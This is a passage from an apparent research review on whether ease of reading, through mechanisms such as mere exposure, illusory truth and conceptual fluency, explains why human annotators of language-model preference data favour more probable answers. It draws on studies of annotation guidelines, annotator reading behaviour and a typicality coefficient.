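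Some other condition might still determine when a hard font helps. This is unlikely for the maths problems, because results across the 17 studies varied no more than chance would predict. Results of the memory studies did vary more than chance would predict, but none of the conditions Xie and colleagues tested, including prior knowledge, subject matter and control over the pace of reading, explained the differences. The delay before testing may matter, since Weissgerber and Reinhard (2017) found no benefit of hard fonts immediately after learning but a clear one two weeks later.

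Defenders can also argue that a replication failed because its text was not hard enough to read. Diemand-Yauman and colleagues discuss an experiment in which people remembered words in 18-point type no better than words in 48-point type. They suggest that the smaller type, which is still larger than normal print, "might not have been disfluent enough". They also suspect that too much difficulty harms learning. Both points are plausible, but they can explain any result unless the right amount of difficulty is measured independently. Defenders can say that a hard font was still too easy if it didn't help, and too hard if it harmed learning.

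Much fluency research is open to the objection that it is circular, because researchers infer how easy something was from the same judgment that ease is supposed to explain. Oppenheimer's account of his toner experiment has this weakness. Researchers can avoid it by measuring ease separately, either by timing how fast people process the material or by asking a different group how hard it is. Song and Schwarz did this by having other students rate how easy the names were to pronounce.

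Where replications measured reading difficulty, the results count against the idea that their materials were weak. In the largest maths replication, participants rated the hard font 3.7 out of 5 for difficulty and the normal one 1.8, a wider gap than between the original fonts (3.08 and 1.54). In the memory studies with self-paced reading, participants spent longer on the hard texts (d = 0.52), so those texts must have been harder to process.

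The same objection applies to typicality bias, because annotators who choose the more probable of two answers may not have found it easier to read.

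## What preference data and studies of annotators show

Zhang and colleagues took their 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers from HelpSteer, a public dataset in which annotators scored language models' answers for correctness, overall helpfulness and other qualities. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt. If correctness captures an answer's real usefulness, α accounts for any remaining link between its probability and its helpfulness score.

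Zhang and colleagues estimated how well the gap in log-probability predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness score:

P(A scores higher than B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × gap))

The gap is A's average log-probability per token minus B's. The estimate of α was 0.57 with the base model Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with the base model GLM 4.5. The standard error was 0.07 for both, so chance is very unlikely to explain the result.

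### What the estimate means for a choice

Suppose two equally correct answers explain why bread rises, a plain one with an average log-probability of −2.0 per token and a technical one with −2.6. The gap of 0.6 is about one standard deviation for these pairs. The plain answer would get the higher helpfulness score 58 times in 100 if α is 0.57, and 60 times if it is 0.65. Zhang and colleagues also report an increase of 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference between an answer one standard deviation less typical than its rival and an answer one standard deviation more typical.

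The preference for the plain answer may be weaker than this across all pairs of equally correct answers. The analysis presumably leaves out pairs with equal helpfulness scores, since neither answer wins. If half of all equally correct pairs tied, and annotators who had to choose between tied answers split evenly, the plain answer would win only 54 times in 100.

The use of averages also affects the argument about mode collapse, in which training sharpens the base model's probabilities by raising them to the power 1 + α/β. In that formula, α multiplies the log-probability of the whole answer. The estimated α multiplies the average log-probability per token, so for answers of n tokens the power is 1 + α/(nβ).

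For example, suppose β is 0.1 and two equally good jokes are each 20 tokens long, one twice as probable as the other. Substituting 0.57 directly into the original formula gives a power of 6.7, which makes the likelier joke 104 times as probable as the other. The corrected formula gives a power of about 1.3, which makes it only 2.4 times as probable. A smaller β would strengthen the effect, and longer answers would weaken it. The measured bias supports a much milder collapse than the original formula suggests.

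### Other explanations for a positive α

Two equally correct answers can still differ in clarity, completeness and tone, which affect how helpful they are, and a base model may well assign a higher probability to the more helpful one. Suppose that in a fifth of the pairs, one answer has an obvious fault, such as garbled wording or ignoring half the question. Annotators always prefer the sound answer, which is also the more probable one in nine out of ten of these pairs. In the remaining pairs, their choices are unrelated to probability, so the more probable answer wins half the time. Overall, the more probable answer wins 58% of the time, even though no annotator prefers text for being typical.

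Correctness scores are also coarse, so answers with the same score may differ in accuracy. Length could matter too, because later words have more context and are often easier to predict. A longer answer may therefore have a higher average log-probability, and a preference for fuller answers could look like a preference for typical ones. HelpSteer's annotators also scored coherence, complexity and verbosity, so adding those scores to the analysis would be a simple check.

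Even without these limitations, the data would provide little evidence about ease, because nobody recorded how long annotators took to read each answer or how easy they found it to read. The annotators also gave each answer its own score, and Zhang and colleagues formed the pairs afterwards, so the analysis does not isolate the effects of comparing two answers.

Zhang and colleagues also used five smaller base models to examine 2,500 pairs from each of four other datasets. They counted how often the preferred answer was also the more probable one. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among the five models.

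| Dataset | Who judged the answers | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI TL;DR (summaries) | People | 51.6% | 56.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | People | 56.2% | 60.8% |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 57.5% | 60.2% |
| Skywork | People and models | 58.8% | 61.7% |

With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about 2 points, so the lowest rate for summaries could be due to chance. Only two of the datasets consist of human judgments, and model judges may respond to probability more than people do. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, compared model judges with people using votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between chatbots' answers. Most of the models they tested favoured low-perplexity answers, those with low average surprisal, more strongly than people did. None of the four analyses matched answers for correctness, so the preferred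 answers may have been better.

Across eight comparisons between a smaller and a larger base model of the same family, the larger model's probabilities agreed with the preferences more often in seven, and the eighth was a tie. Larger models generally predict reading times less well, so if ease of reading drove the choices, the smaller models should have done at least as well. Larger models contain more knowledge, which may help them give higher probability to good answers. These comparisons are weak evidence, however, because most of the differences are only 1 to 3 points.

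### When models' writing becomes predictable

If annotators' preferences make models' writing more typical, the change should appear when models are trained on those preferences. This training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Nik Khah and Bahreini followed two families of models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through both steps. They had the models write 1,389 very short stories and measured how predictable each story was to a base model from the other family.

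Almost all of the drop in surprise came at the imitation step. Measured by an unrelated model, average surprise per token in Zephyr's stories was 24.9% below its original level after imitation and 24.0% below it after preference training. For OLMo-2, the figures were 9.2% and 7.0%. Preference training therefore didn't make the stories more predictable to the unrelated model. The stories did become more predictable to the family's own fully trained model at that step, but this is partly circular because a model's own writing is easy for it to predict.

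Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the models judge pairs of stories. If preference data favor predictable text, a model trained on them might learn to favor it too. But when they asked which story was better, no trained model's estimated preference for the more predictable story exceeded its base model's by as much as 1 percentage point. Because the study used only ten writing prompts, an increase of up to about 5 points remains possible for the pairs that differed most. The judges were also small models, so the result is only indirect evidence about people.

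### Pairs that differ in one feature

Rewriting an answer can separate the effect of its wording from that of its content. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer questions, rewrite each answer to add one feature, such as jargon, and then rewrite the result to remove that feature, so that both versions in a pair were rewrites. In one pair, the plain version was that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while in the jargon version exercise promoted "adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization".

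For each feature, Bharadwaj and colleagues had three people judge each of 100 pairs of answers and took the majority choice. They also ran four reward models on the same pairs. They then examined 2,500 pairs from the Skywork data, which the reward models had been trained on. Among the pairs where only one answer had the feature, they counted how often that answer was preferred.

| Feature | People chose the version with it | Reward models chose it | Preferred in the training data |
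|---|---|---|---|
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | 54.4% |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% | |
| List formatting | About 90% | 89.5% | 65.5% |

People chose the plain version over the jargon version about four times in five. This is good evidence that hard wording makes an answer less likely to be chosen in a side-by-side comparison. But plain words also serve most people better when they ask an everyday question, so the result doesn't show that annotators overvalue ease. The rewrites were also extreme, and two competent answers rarely differ this much in difficulty.

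In the training data, by contrast, answers with jargon won slightly more often than they lost. Jargon in ordinary answers probably tends to come with other qualities, such as more detail or expertise, which the rewriting experiment kept roughly constant. Part of the difference may also arise because models supplied some of the training labels. A feature can be more common in preferred answers even though people dislike the feature itself. The same could be true of typicality, since α is also a correlation in existing preference data.

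People also preferred the shorter version in about two-thirds of pairs. The rewriting had added words but little information, so this does not conflict with a preference for longer answers that say more. People overwhelmingly preferred lists, perhaps because they are easier to scan or make an answer's organisation clearer. In a much smaller check in *Judging the Judges* (2026), two annotators chose the version with markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, in 57% of 60 judgments. The margin of error was 13 points, so they may have had no preference.

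Reward models chose jargon more than twice as often as people did. A chatbot's habits can therefore come from a reward model's errors in predicting what people like, so its style is not a reliable guide to annotators' tastes.

### How annotators read two responses

Only one study, by de Langis and colleagues, recorded annotators' reading. Three people judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses from an existing preference dataset. Rereading meant leaving part of a response and later returning to it for at least one second. People reread the response they chose in 38.4% of trials and the one they rejected in 25.4%. Of those who reread anything, 74% returned to their chosen response last, which de Langis and colleagues interpret as a final check.

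Annotators also skipped an average of 22 words in the rejected response and 16 in the chosen one, mostly towards the end. Many seem to have formed an opinion partway through. If so, the opening of a response may count for more than the rest, and annotators might reject a response with a hard first paragraph that they would have preferred had they read it all.

These figures don't show whether ease of reading affected the choice. People may skip the rest of a response because it is tiring to read or because they can already see that it is wrong. Slow reading is just as ambiguous, since interest can slow a reader down as much as difficulty can. The annotator who chose the rambling response about mayonnaise, for example, spent longest on its odd phrase about a weapon.

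Annotators who disagreed with each other also seemed to hesitate more. They took longer per word than those who agreed (338 milliseconds against 315) and were more likely to go back and forth between the responses. Annotators' choices matched the original label only 59% of the time, when random choices would match it 50% of the time. With so little agreement about which response is better, even a weak influence such as ease of reading could decide many choices.

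De Langis and colleagues have released their data, so other researchers could test the fluency explanation more directly. They could calculate each response's surprisal and reading time per word, and see whether annotators tend to choose the response they read faster. If more probable responses were chosen equally often whether or not people read them faster, fluency would be an unlikely explanation. However, the annotators had to uncover the text with a mouse, which slows people down and may make them read differently.

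### Readability and other judgments of AI text

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, asked 254 Czech participants which of two passages was easier to read. Each participant saw 17 pairs of passages about 100 words long. In each pair, one passage came from a human-written text and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants found the human passage easier in only about 30% of pairs.

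Participants then had to say which passage a human had written, and they tended to pick the one they had found easier. The odds of a correct answer were higher when they had found the human passage easier, by a factor of about eight among those who received no feedback and about three among those who learned the right answer after every pair. Participants apparently took ease as a sign of human authorship and relied on it less once they learned that it misled them.

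This is some of the closest evidence that how easy a text feels to read can influence another judgment when people compare two texts. However, people were asked about ease just before they were asked about authorship, which may have encouraged them to connect the two. People who liked a passage may also have been more willing to call it both easy and human.

Ease seems to affect opinions of quality less consistently. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, gave 20 language-technology researchers passages from scientific papers alongside versions that GPT-3.5 had tried to improve. Two of them compared each of the 200 pairs. The researchers tended to find the AI version clearer (d = 0.38), on a measure that included how smoothly the text read, and more exciting (d = 0.26). They found it only slightly more authentic (d = 0.12), and the difference in trustworthiness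 was not significant (d = 0.10).

If ease made everything about a text seem better, perceived trustworthiness should have risen more. But the researchers were experts comparing passages with nearly the same content, so they may have seen little reason to trust one more than the other. GPT-3.5's versions tended to have longer and more complex words, so readers can evidently find a passage smoother despite its harder vocabulary, perhaps because its sentences connect better.

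Within each experimental condition of *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), a study in which about 400 people talked to an AI assistant, neither the readability nor the length of the assistant's answers correlated reliably with how much people changed their minds. The researchers measured readability with a standard formula. They did not vary it separately, so the experiment could have missed an effect.

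In *Beyond "Made with AI"* (2026), 81 people failed to tell fluent false text from true text. They rated the false text 6.28 on average and the true text 5.78, a difference well within chance. The paper calls this a "Fluency Trap", but the comparison doesn't show that fluency misled them, because people who didn't know the facts would have done no better with clumsy text.

### Whether readers now dislike AI style

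Many readers have learned to recognise chatbot prose, so its familiarity may now count against it. The style is also not typical of human writing. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, had base models and their post-trained versions continue the same human-written openings, then measured how much of each continuation matched word sequences in a huge collection of text from before 2023. In all five kinds of writing tested, including news and fiction, the post-trained models' text matched the collection less than the base models' did.

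That finding fits poorly with a simple version of the typicality account. If training mainly pushed models towards the most common human phrasing, their text should overlap more with human writing. But overlap in exact wording is a crude measure of typicality, and other parts of training also change a model's style. Readers who find the style familiar may have learned it mostly from chatbots, so its familiarity will depend on how much they use chatbots.

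Most of the evidence that people dislike the style comes from what they say about it. Miletić and Falk interviewed five of their participants. The five were generally negative about AI writing, even though participants' ratings favoured it overall. Most had guessed which texts were AI-assisted, but they weren't sure of their guesses.

Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026), in *LLM or Human?*, separated the effect of the text on readers' preferences from the effect of beliefs about who wrote it. They showed 69 people with training in machine learning three abstracts of the same paper: the original, an AI-edited version and one written by AI from the full paper. Only one group knew how each abstract had been written. Overall, people chose the edited version 45% of the time and each of the others 27 to 28% of the time. This preference came mainly from the group who knew. The other group showed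 no clear preference and could not identify the authorship better than chance.

Readers who knew AI was involved didn't reject its involvement, at least when a person had written the first draft. Readers who didn't know the source neither clearly liked nor disliked the AI's wording, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest preference. Akpinar and colleagues also cite studies in which people preferred AI-written answers until they learned where the answers came from. Annotators usually know that a model wrote both responses, so a general distrust of AI should lower their opinion of both and seldom affect which one they choose.

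## Which mechanisms can act on an annotator comparing two responses

A psychological effect can influence annotators only if their work provides the conditions it needs. For instance, repetition can't make a passage more likeable if nobody reads it twice. Several teams have published their instructions to annotators, so we can check whether the work meets these conditions. We mostly have to infer whether an effect then occurs, because few researchers have tested these effects on annotators directly.

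### The conditions of annotation work

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had people chat with a language model about anything they liked. At each turn, people saw two responses and chose the more helpful and honest one, which then became part of the conversation. The researchers largely let them decide what counted as helpful and did not expect them to check many facts.

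Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) asked much more of their annotators in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. The annotators saw a conversation and two possible final responses, about 1,000 words in all, which takes over three minutes to read at 300 words a minute. They scored each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, and justified each helpfulness score in 50 to 250 words. Then they chose the better response and explained the choice in a sentence or two. They could search the web but not use AI tools.

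Annotators who favour clear text are often following instructions. Wang, Zeng and colleagues ranked clarity third, after overall helpfulness and correctness, and told annotators to generally prefer answers that are "easier to understand". *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) listed clear language first among its examples of helpful behaviour. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) gave clarity more weight than accuracy when annotators compared summaries of Reddit posts.

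Most annotators have minutes for each pair, whereas people in trivia experiments usually spend seconds on each statement. In *HREF* (2024), annotators took an average of three minutes per pair. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* (2026) says two to five minutes is typical. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues estimated 2.5 minutes of reading and 1.5 minutes for each comparison of summaries of book passages. Annotators for *JudgmentBench* (2026) could take up to 20 minutes.

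Projects also differ in whether annotators can report a tie. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, while *JudgmentBench* instructed annotators to choose "even if it feels like a coin toss". Wang, Zeng and colleagues also disallowed ties and told annotators to slightly prefer the shorter of two equally good responses. Ease of reading can decide more comparisons when annotators are forced to choose.

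The number of pairs each person judges varies widely. Wang, Zeng and colleagues collected three to five judgments on each of 40,476 pairs from over 6,400 people, or roughly 20 to 30 pairs per person. The figures in *HelpSteer2* (2024) imply about 30 to 50. About 20 people supplied some 80% of the data for Bai and colleagues. If that share applies to all 162,000 comparisons, each of those people judged about 6,500 pairs on average and read 13,000 responses.

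### Repeated passages and repeated styles

Passages seldom recur between pairs, but an annotator may reread a response or see it again because it stays on the screen as the conversation continues. Stiennon and colleagues had annotators write down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, so the annotators probably read each summary at least twice. This applied to both summaries in a pair, so it should not have favoured either. Mere exposure to a particular passage can therefore explain very few choices.

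Annotators see the same styles repeatedly. If liking follows a logarithmic curve, 114 responses in a style produce about half the gain that 13,000 do, so someone who judges only a few dozen pairs could develop a good part of any liking that a prolific annotator does. Experiments on structural mere exposure suggest that liking can spread to new items with the same structure, but they used letter strings and coloured grids rather than prose.

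A familiar style can affect the choice only if the two responses also differ in style. Wang, Zeng and colleagues always paired responses from two different models, whereas Bai and colleagues sometimes took both from the same model. At work, annotators see the style of chatbots more than any other, and a base model trained mainly on human writing might assign stock chatbot phrases a lower probability than plainer alternatives. Exposure at work could then weaken annotators' preference for text to which the base model assigns a high probability, while a lifetime of ordinary reading would strengthen it.

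Stiennon and colleagues collected some indirect evidence on whether mere exposure affects annotators. To check whether annotators' standards were shifting, they included comparisons between a model's summaries and human-written ones in most batches. If annotators had come to like the model's style, they should have chosen its summaries more often over time, but the rate stayed roughly constant. This is a weak test of mere exposure, because the model had learned to imitate the human summaries and may have had little style of its own.

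Familiarity can also turn into annoyance. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied the phrase "rather than" in language-technology papers, where it was about seven times as frequent in 2026 as in 2019. Two of the researchers labelled examples without knowing their source. They found almost none of the 2019 uses annoying but about one in ten of the 2026 uses, though they seldom agreed on which. Yet raters of preference data, a mix of people and models, favoured responses with the phrase.

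Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that comparing pairs hides the irritation that repetition causes. A contrast can make a single response look careful, while the irritation builds up over many texts. Comparing pairs also limits the effect of boredom, because an annotator who is tired of a phrase will mark down both responses if both contain it. Boredom can change the choice only when one response avoids the phrase.

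Annotators can also get bored with the work itself. In a survey by Ouyang and colleagues, 6 of 19 annotators agreed that the task was repetitive and 7 disagreed, but the survey was voluntary and the most bored may not have replied. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports that when three people labelled the sentiment of texts, their runs of the same label grew from about 1.5 labels to between 1.7 and 1.9 in later batches. This may be a sign of fatigue, but the order of the texts could also explain it.

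*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises the possibility that such changes in an annotator's state systematically distort preference labels. Fatigue could either strengthen or weaken the effect of reading ease. A tired annotator who still reads both responses may rely more on how easy they feel to read, as people did when they had to remember a number. One who keeps clicking "Response 1" without reading adds only noise, which weakens any measured preference for typical text.

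### Ease of print and ease of meaning

Two responses differ in perceptual ease mainly because of their layout, and annotators may be instructed to reward good layout. Wang, Zeng and colleagues counted readable formatting, such as suitable paragraphs, lists and tables, as part of clarity. A good list also shows how the points relate, so some of its advantage may come from conceptual ease.

The responses in almost every pair differ at least slightly in conceptual ease, and seeing them together may make the difference more noticeable. Some instructions discourage this comparison. *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?* told annotators to consider each response on its own merits, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues did not let annotators mention the other response when justifying a helpfulness score. Annotators may still compare the two privately.

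If plain wording raised an answer's score for correctness as well as for clarity, that would be a clear sign of bias. Researchers could test this by having annotators score plain and tangled versions of the same answer for both qualities. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

Annotators' written reasons show that they at least think about clarity. Wang, Zeng and colleagues searched these reasons for keywords and found that 49.5% contained words related to coherence, such as "clear", "confusing" or "structure". Only 9.2% contained words related to complexity, such as "easier" or "simple". The coherence keywords also cover relevance and formatting, so the 49.5% figure overstates how often annotators mention ease.

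Annotators also tend to agree on which response they prefer even when they score both as equally helpful. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) found an overall preference for one response in 45.5% of such pairs. Some of this agreement is chance, since three people choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time, and keeping only the three most similar of up to five judgments raises that rate. The rest could reflect ease of reading, or differences in helpfulness too small to show on a five-point scale.

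### Claims the annotator already knows

Annotators have already come across many common claims, so the illusory truth effect can influence their choice when only one response makes a familiar claim. Searching the web for the claims that matter should reduce the effect. Bai and colleagues' annotators often preferred responses with web addresses that didn't work, so they evidently skipped some easy checks.

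*WebGPT* (Nakano et al., 2021) gave familiar claims an explicit advantage by making familiarity part of the standard for judging them. Annotators judged whether each claim was supported, either by a reliable reference or because it was common knowledge. They did not have to research whether the answer was accurate, which saved a great deal of work. However, a popular myth can easily pass as common knowledge without the reference that its correction would need.

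### A thought experiment about shared claims

Two responses to the same question often make some of the same claims, so the one the annotator reads second partly repeats the first. No published study seems to have tested whether this repetition affects which response the annotator chooses, and the predictions here are inferences from experiments with single statements.

Suppose an annotator is comparing two answers to the question of why bread goes stale faster in the fridge. Both answers make the same three claims about how starch changes as it cools, in different words. The first also says that freezing almost stops the process, and the second says that toasting partly reverses it. The annotator knows nothing about starch and judges the accuracy of each answer by how true its claims seem on average.

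If an annotator would rate the truth of a new claim at 4.1 on a seven-point scale and a repeated claim at 4.5, a difference close to the one Henderson and colleagues found, the first answer averages 4.1. The second averages (3 × 4.5 + 4.1) / 4 = 4.4, because three of its four claims already appeared in the first. If the annotator reads the answers in the opposite order, the other answer gets the 0.3 advantage. If the answers share only one claim, the advantage shrinks to 0.1.

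Annotators should therefore tend to choose the answer they read second, and more so when the answers overlap more. This prediction assumes that they form an opinion of each answer as they finish it. If they wait until they have read both, the shared claims should seem equally familiar in each, and the order should not matter. Rereading the first answer would also reduce the effect of order.

In laboratory experiments, judging whether a statement is true on first seeing it removes most of the effect of repeating it later. An annotator who scores the first answer for correctness before starting the second has already judged the claims that appear in both, so rereading them should change little. The order effect should therefore be weaker in Wang, Zeng and colleagues' procedure, if annotators score the answers one at a time, than in Bai and colleagues' procedure, where they only chose a response.

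Repetition could even favour the first answer. By the time the annotator reaches the second, they have already read three of its four claims, so it may seem to add little. A careful annotator would avoid both errors. Agreement between two answers is some evidence that the shared claims are true, but it supports them equally in both.

Existing data on position are inconclusive. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, annotators preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of pairs and Response 1 in 36.5%, a gap too large to be chance. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues suggest that people may favour what they read last, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. *HelpSteer3-Preference*, where annotators scored each response before comparing them, found no overall preference for either position, and neither did de Langis and colleagues when they randomised the positions. But annotators may not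 have read the responses in the order they appeared on the screen, and none of these analyses considered how much the responses overlapped.

The mouse-tracking data from de Langis and colleagues could provide a better test, because they show which response each person read first. Researchers could measure the overlap between the two responses and see whether the one read second wins more often when the overlap is large. They would need to use the order of first reading, since people who reread tend to finish with the response they choose. With about 3,000 trials split into high and low overlap, they could probably detect a difference of about 5 percentage points.

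Even if the order effect is real, it should not favour typical text when two answers appear in random order, since either can come second. But repetition could favour typical text when annotators rank more than two answers. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank between four and nine outputs for each prompt. Suppose four of five outputs say dough should rise for an hour and one says three hours. By the time of the ranking, the annotator has read "an hour" four times, so that answer may seem truer whatever order the outputs appear in. If a base model also assigns that answer a higher probability, the result would look like typicality bias.

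The common answer may be correct. But several outputs may come from the same model and repeat the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent bakers.

### What annotators take ease to mean

A naive theory that difficulty shows expertise works against typicality bias if the harder response is also the less probable one.

Wang, Zeng and colleagues told annotators to penalise very technical answers when an accessible one was possible, which discouraged the naive theory that complex language shows more knowledge. But their scale for complexity of language ran from "Basic", which young children could understand, to "Expert", and those labels could encourage the same theory. When two responses were equal in every other respect, annotators could also follow their own taste in complexity, so the guidelines would not stop them from applying a naive theory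 that favoured either complex or simple language.

An annotator who recognises that a response reads smoothly because a model wrote it could discount that smoothness. Since models usually wrote both responses, discounting can change the choice only if one is smoother. It should then reduce the smoother response's advantage, and an annotator who corrects too much might prefer the rougher one.

Instructions can also lead annotators to discount fluency, even when they haven't noticed its effect on them. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators of news summaries to put less emphasis on how smoothly the sentences flowed, because the human-written summaries had started as bullet points. Such an instruction is easier to apply to sentence flow than to the general impression of truth that smooth writing may create, because people may not realize that this impression comes from the wording.

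### The mechanisms compared

The table gives the expected direction of each effect when the two responses are otherwise equally good.

| Mechanism | What it requires | Whether the task provides it | Expected direction | Strength of support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mere exposure to a passage | The same passage more than once | Rarely, apart from rereading | Towards the passage read more often | Good for simple items, but the effect is often small |
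| Mere exposure to a style | Many texts in one style, and a pair that differs in style | Plausibly, most of all for prolific annotators | Towards the familiar style, or away from it after boredom | Weak, with no direct test on prose |
| Perceptual ease | A difference in how easy the text is to see | Mostly only through layout | Towards the tidier response | Good for the looks of simple images, doubtful for belief |
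| Conceptual ease | A difference in wording or order | In almost every pair | Towards the clearer response, often the more probable one | Moderate, but hard to separate from the merits of clarity |
| Illusory truth from earlier life | A familiar claim in only one response, which the annotator can't verify | Often, less so with fact-checking | Towards the familiar claim | Strong in the laboratory, untested in annotation |
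| Illusory truth from shared claims | Overlapping responses, each judged as the annotator finishes it | Often, unless annotators judge accuracy at first reading | Towards the response read second | Inference only |
| Naive theory that difficulty shows expertise | An annotator who holds it and can't check the content | Sometimes, mainly on technical subjects | Towards the harder response | Mixed |
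| Discounting | An irrelevant cause of ease that the annotator notices more in one response | Sometimes | Away from the smoother response | Mixed |

The illusory truth effect is a poor explanation for the α that Zhang and colleagues estimated from HelpSteer, even though it has the strongest laboratory support of the effects in the table. Both responses in each pair had the same correctness score, so the comparison would have removed most of any advantage that a familiar claim gained by seeming accurate. It might even have reversed that advantage, since a response full of familiar claims could earn the same score with less real accuracy. Conceptual ease is a better candidate, because a clearer response can seem more helpful without seeming more correct.
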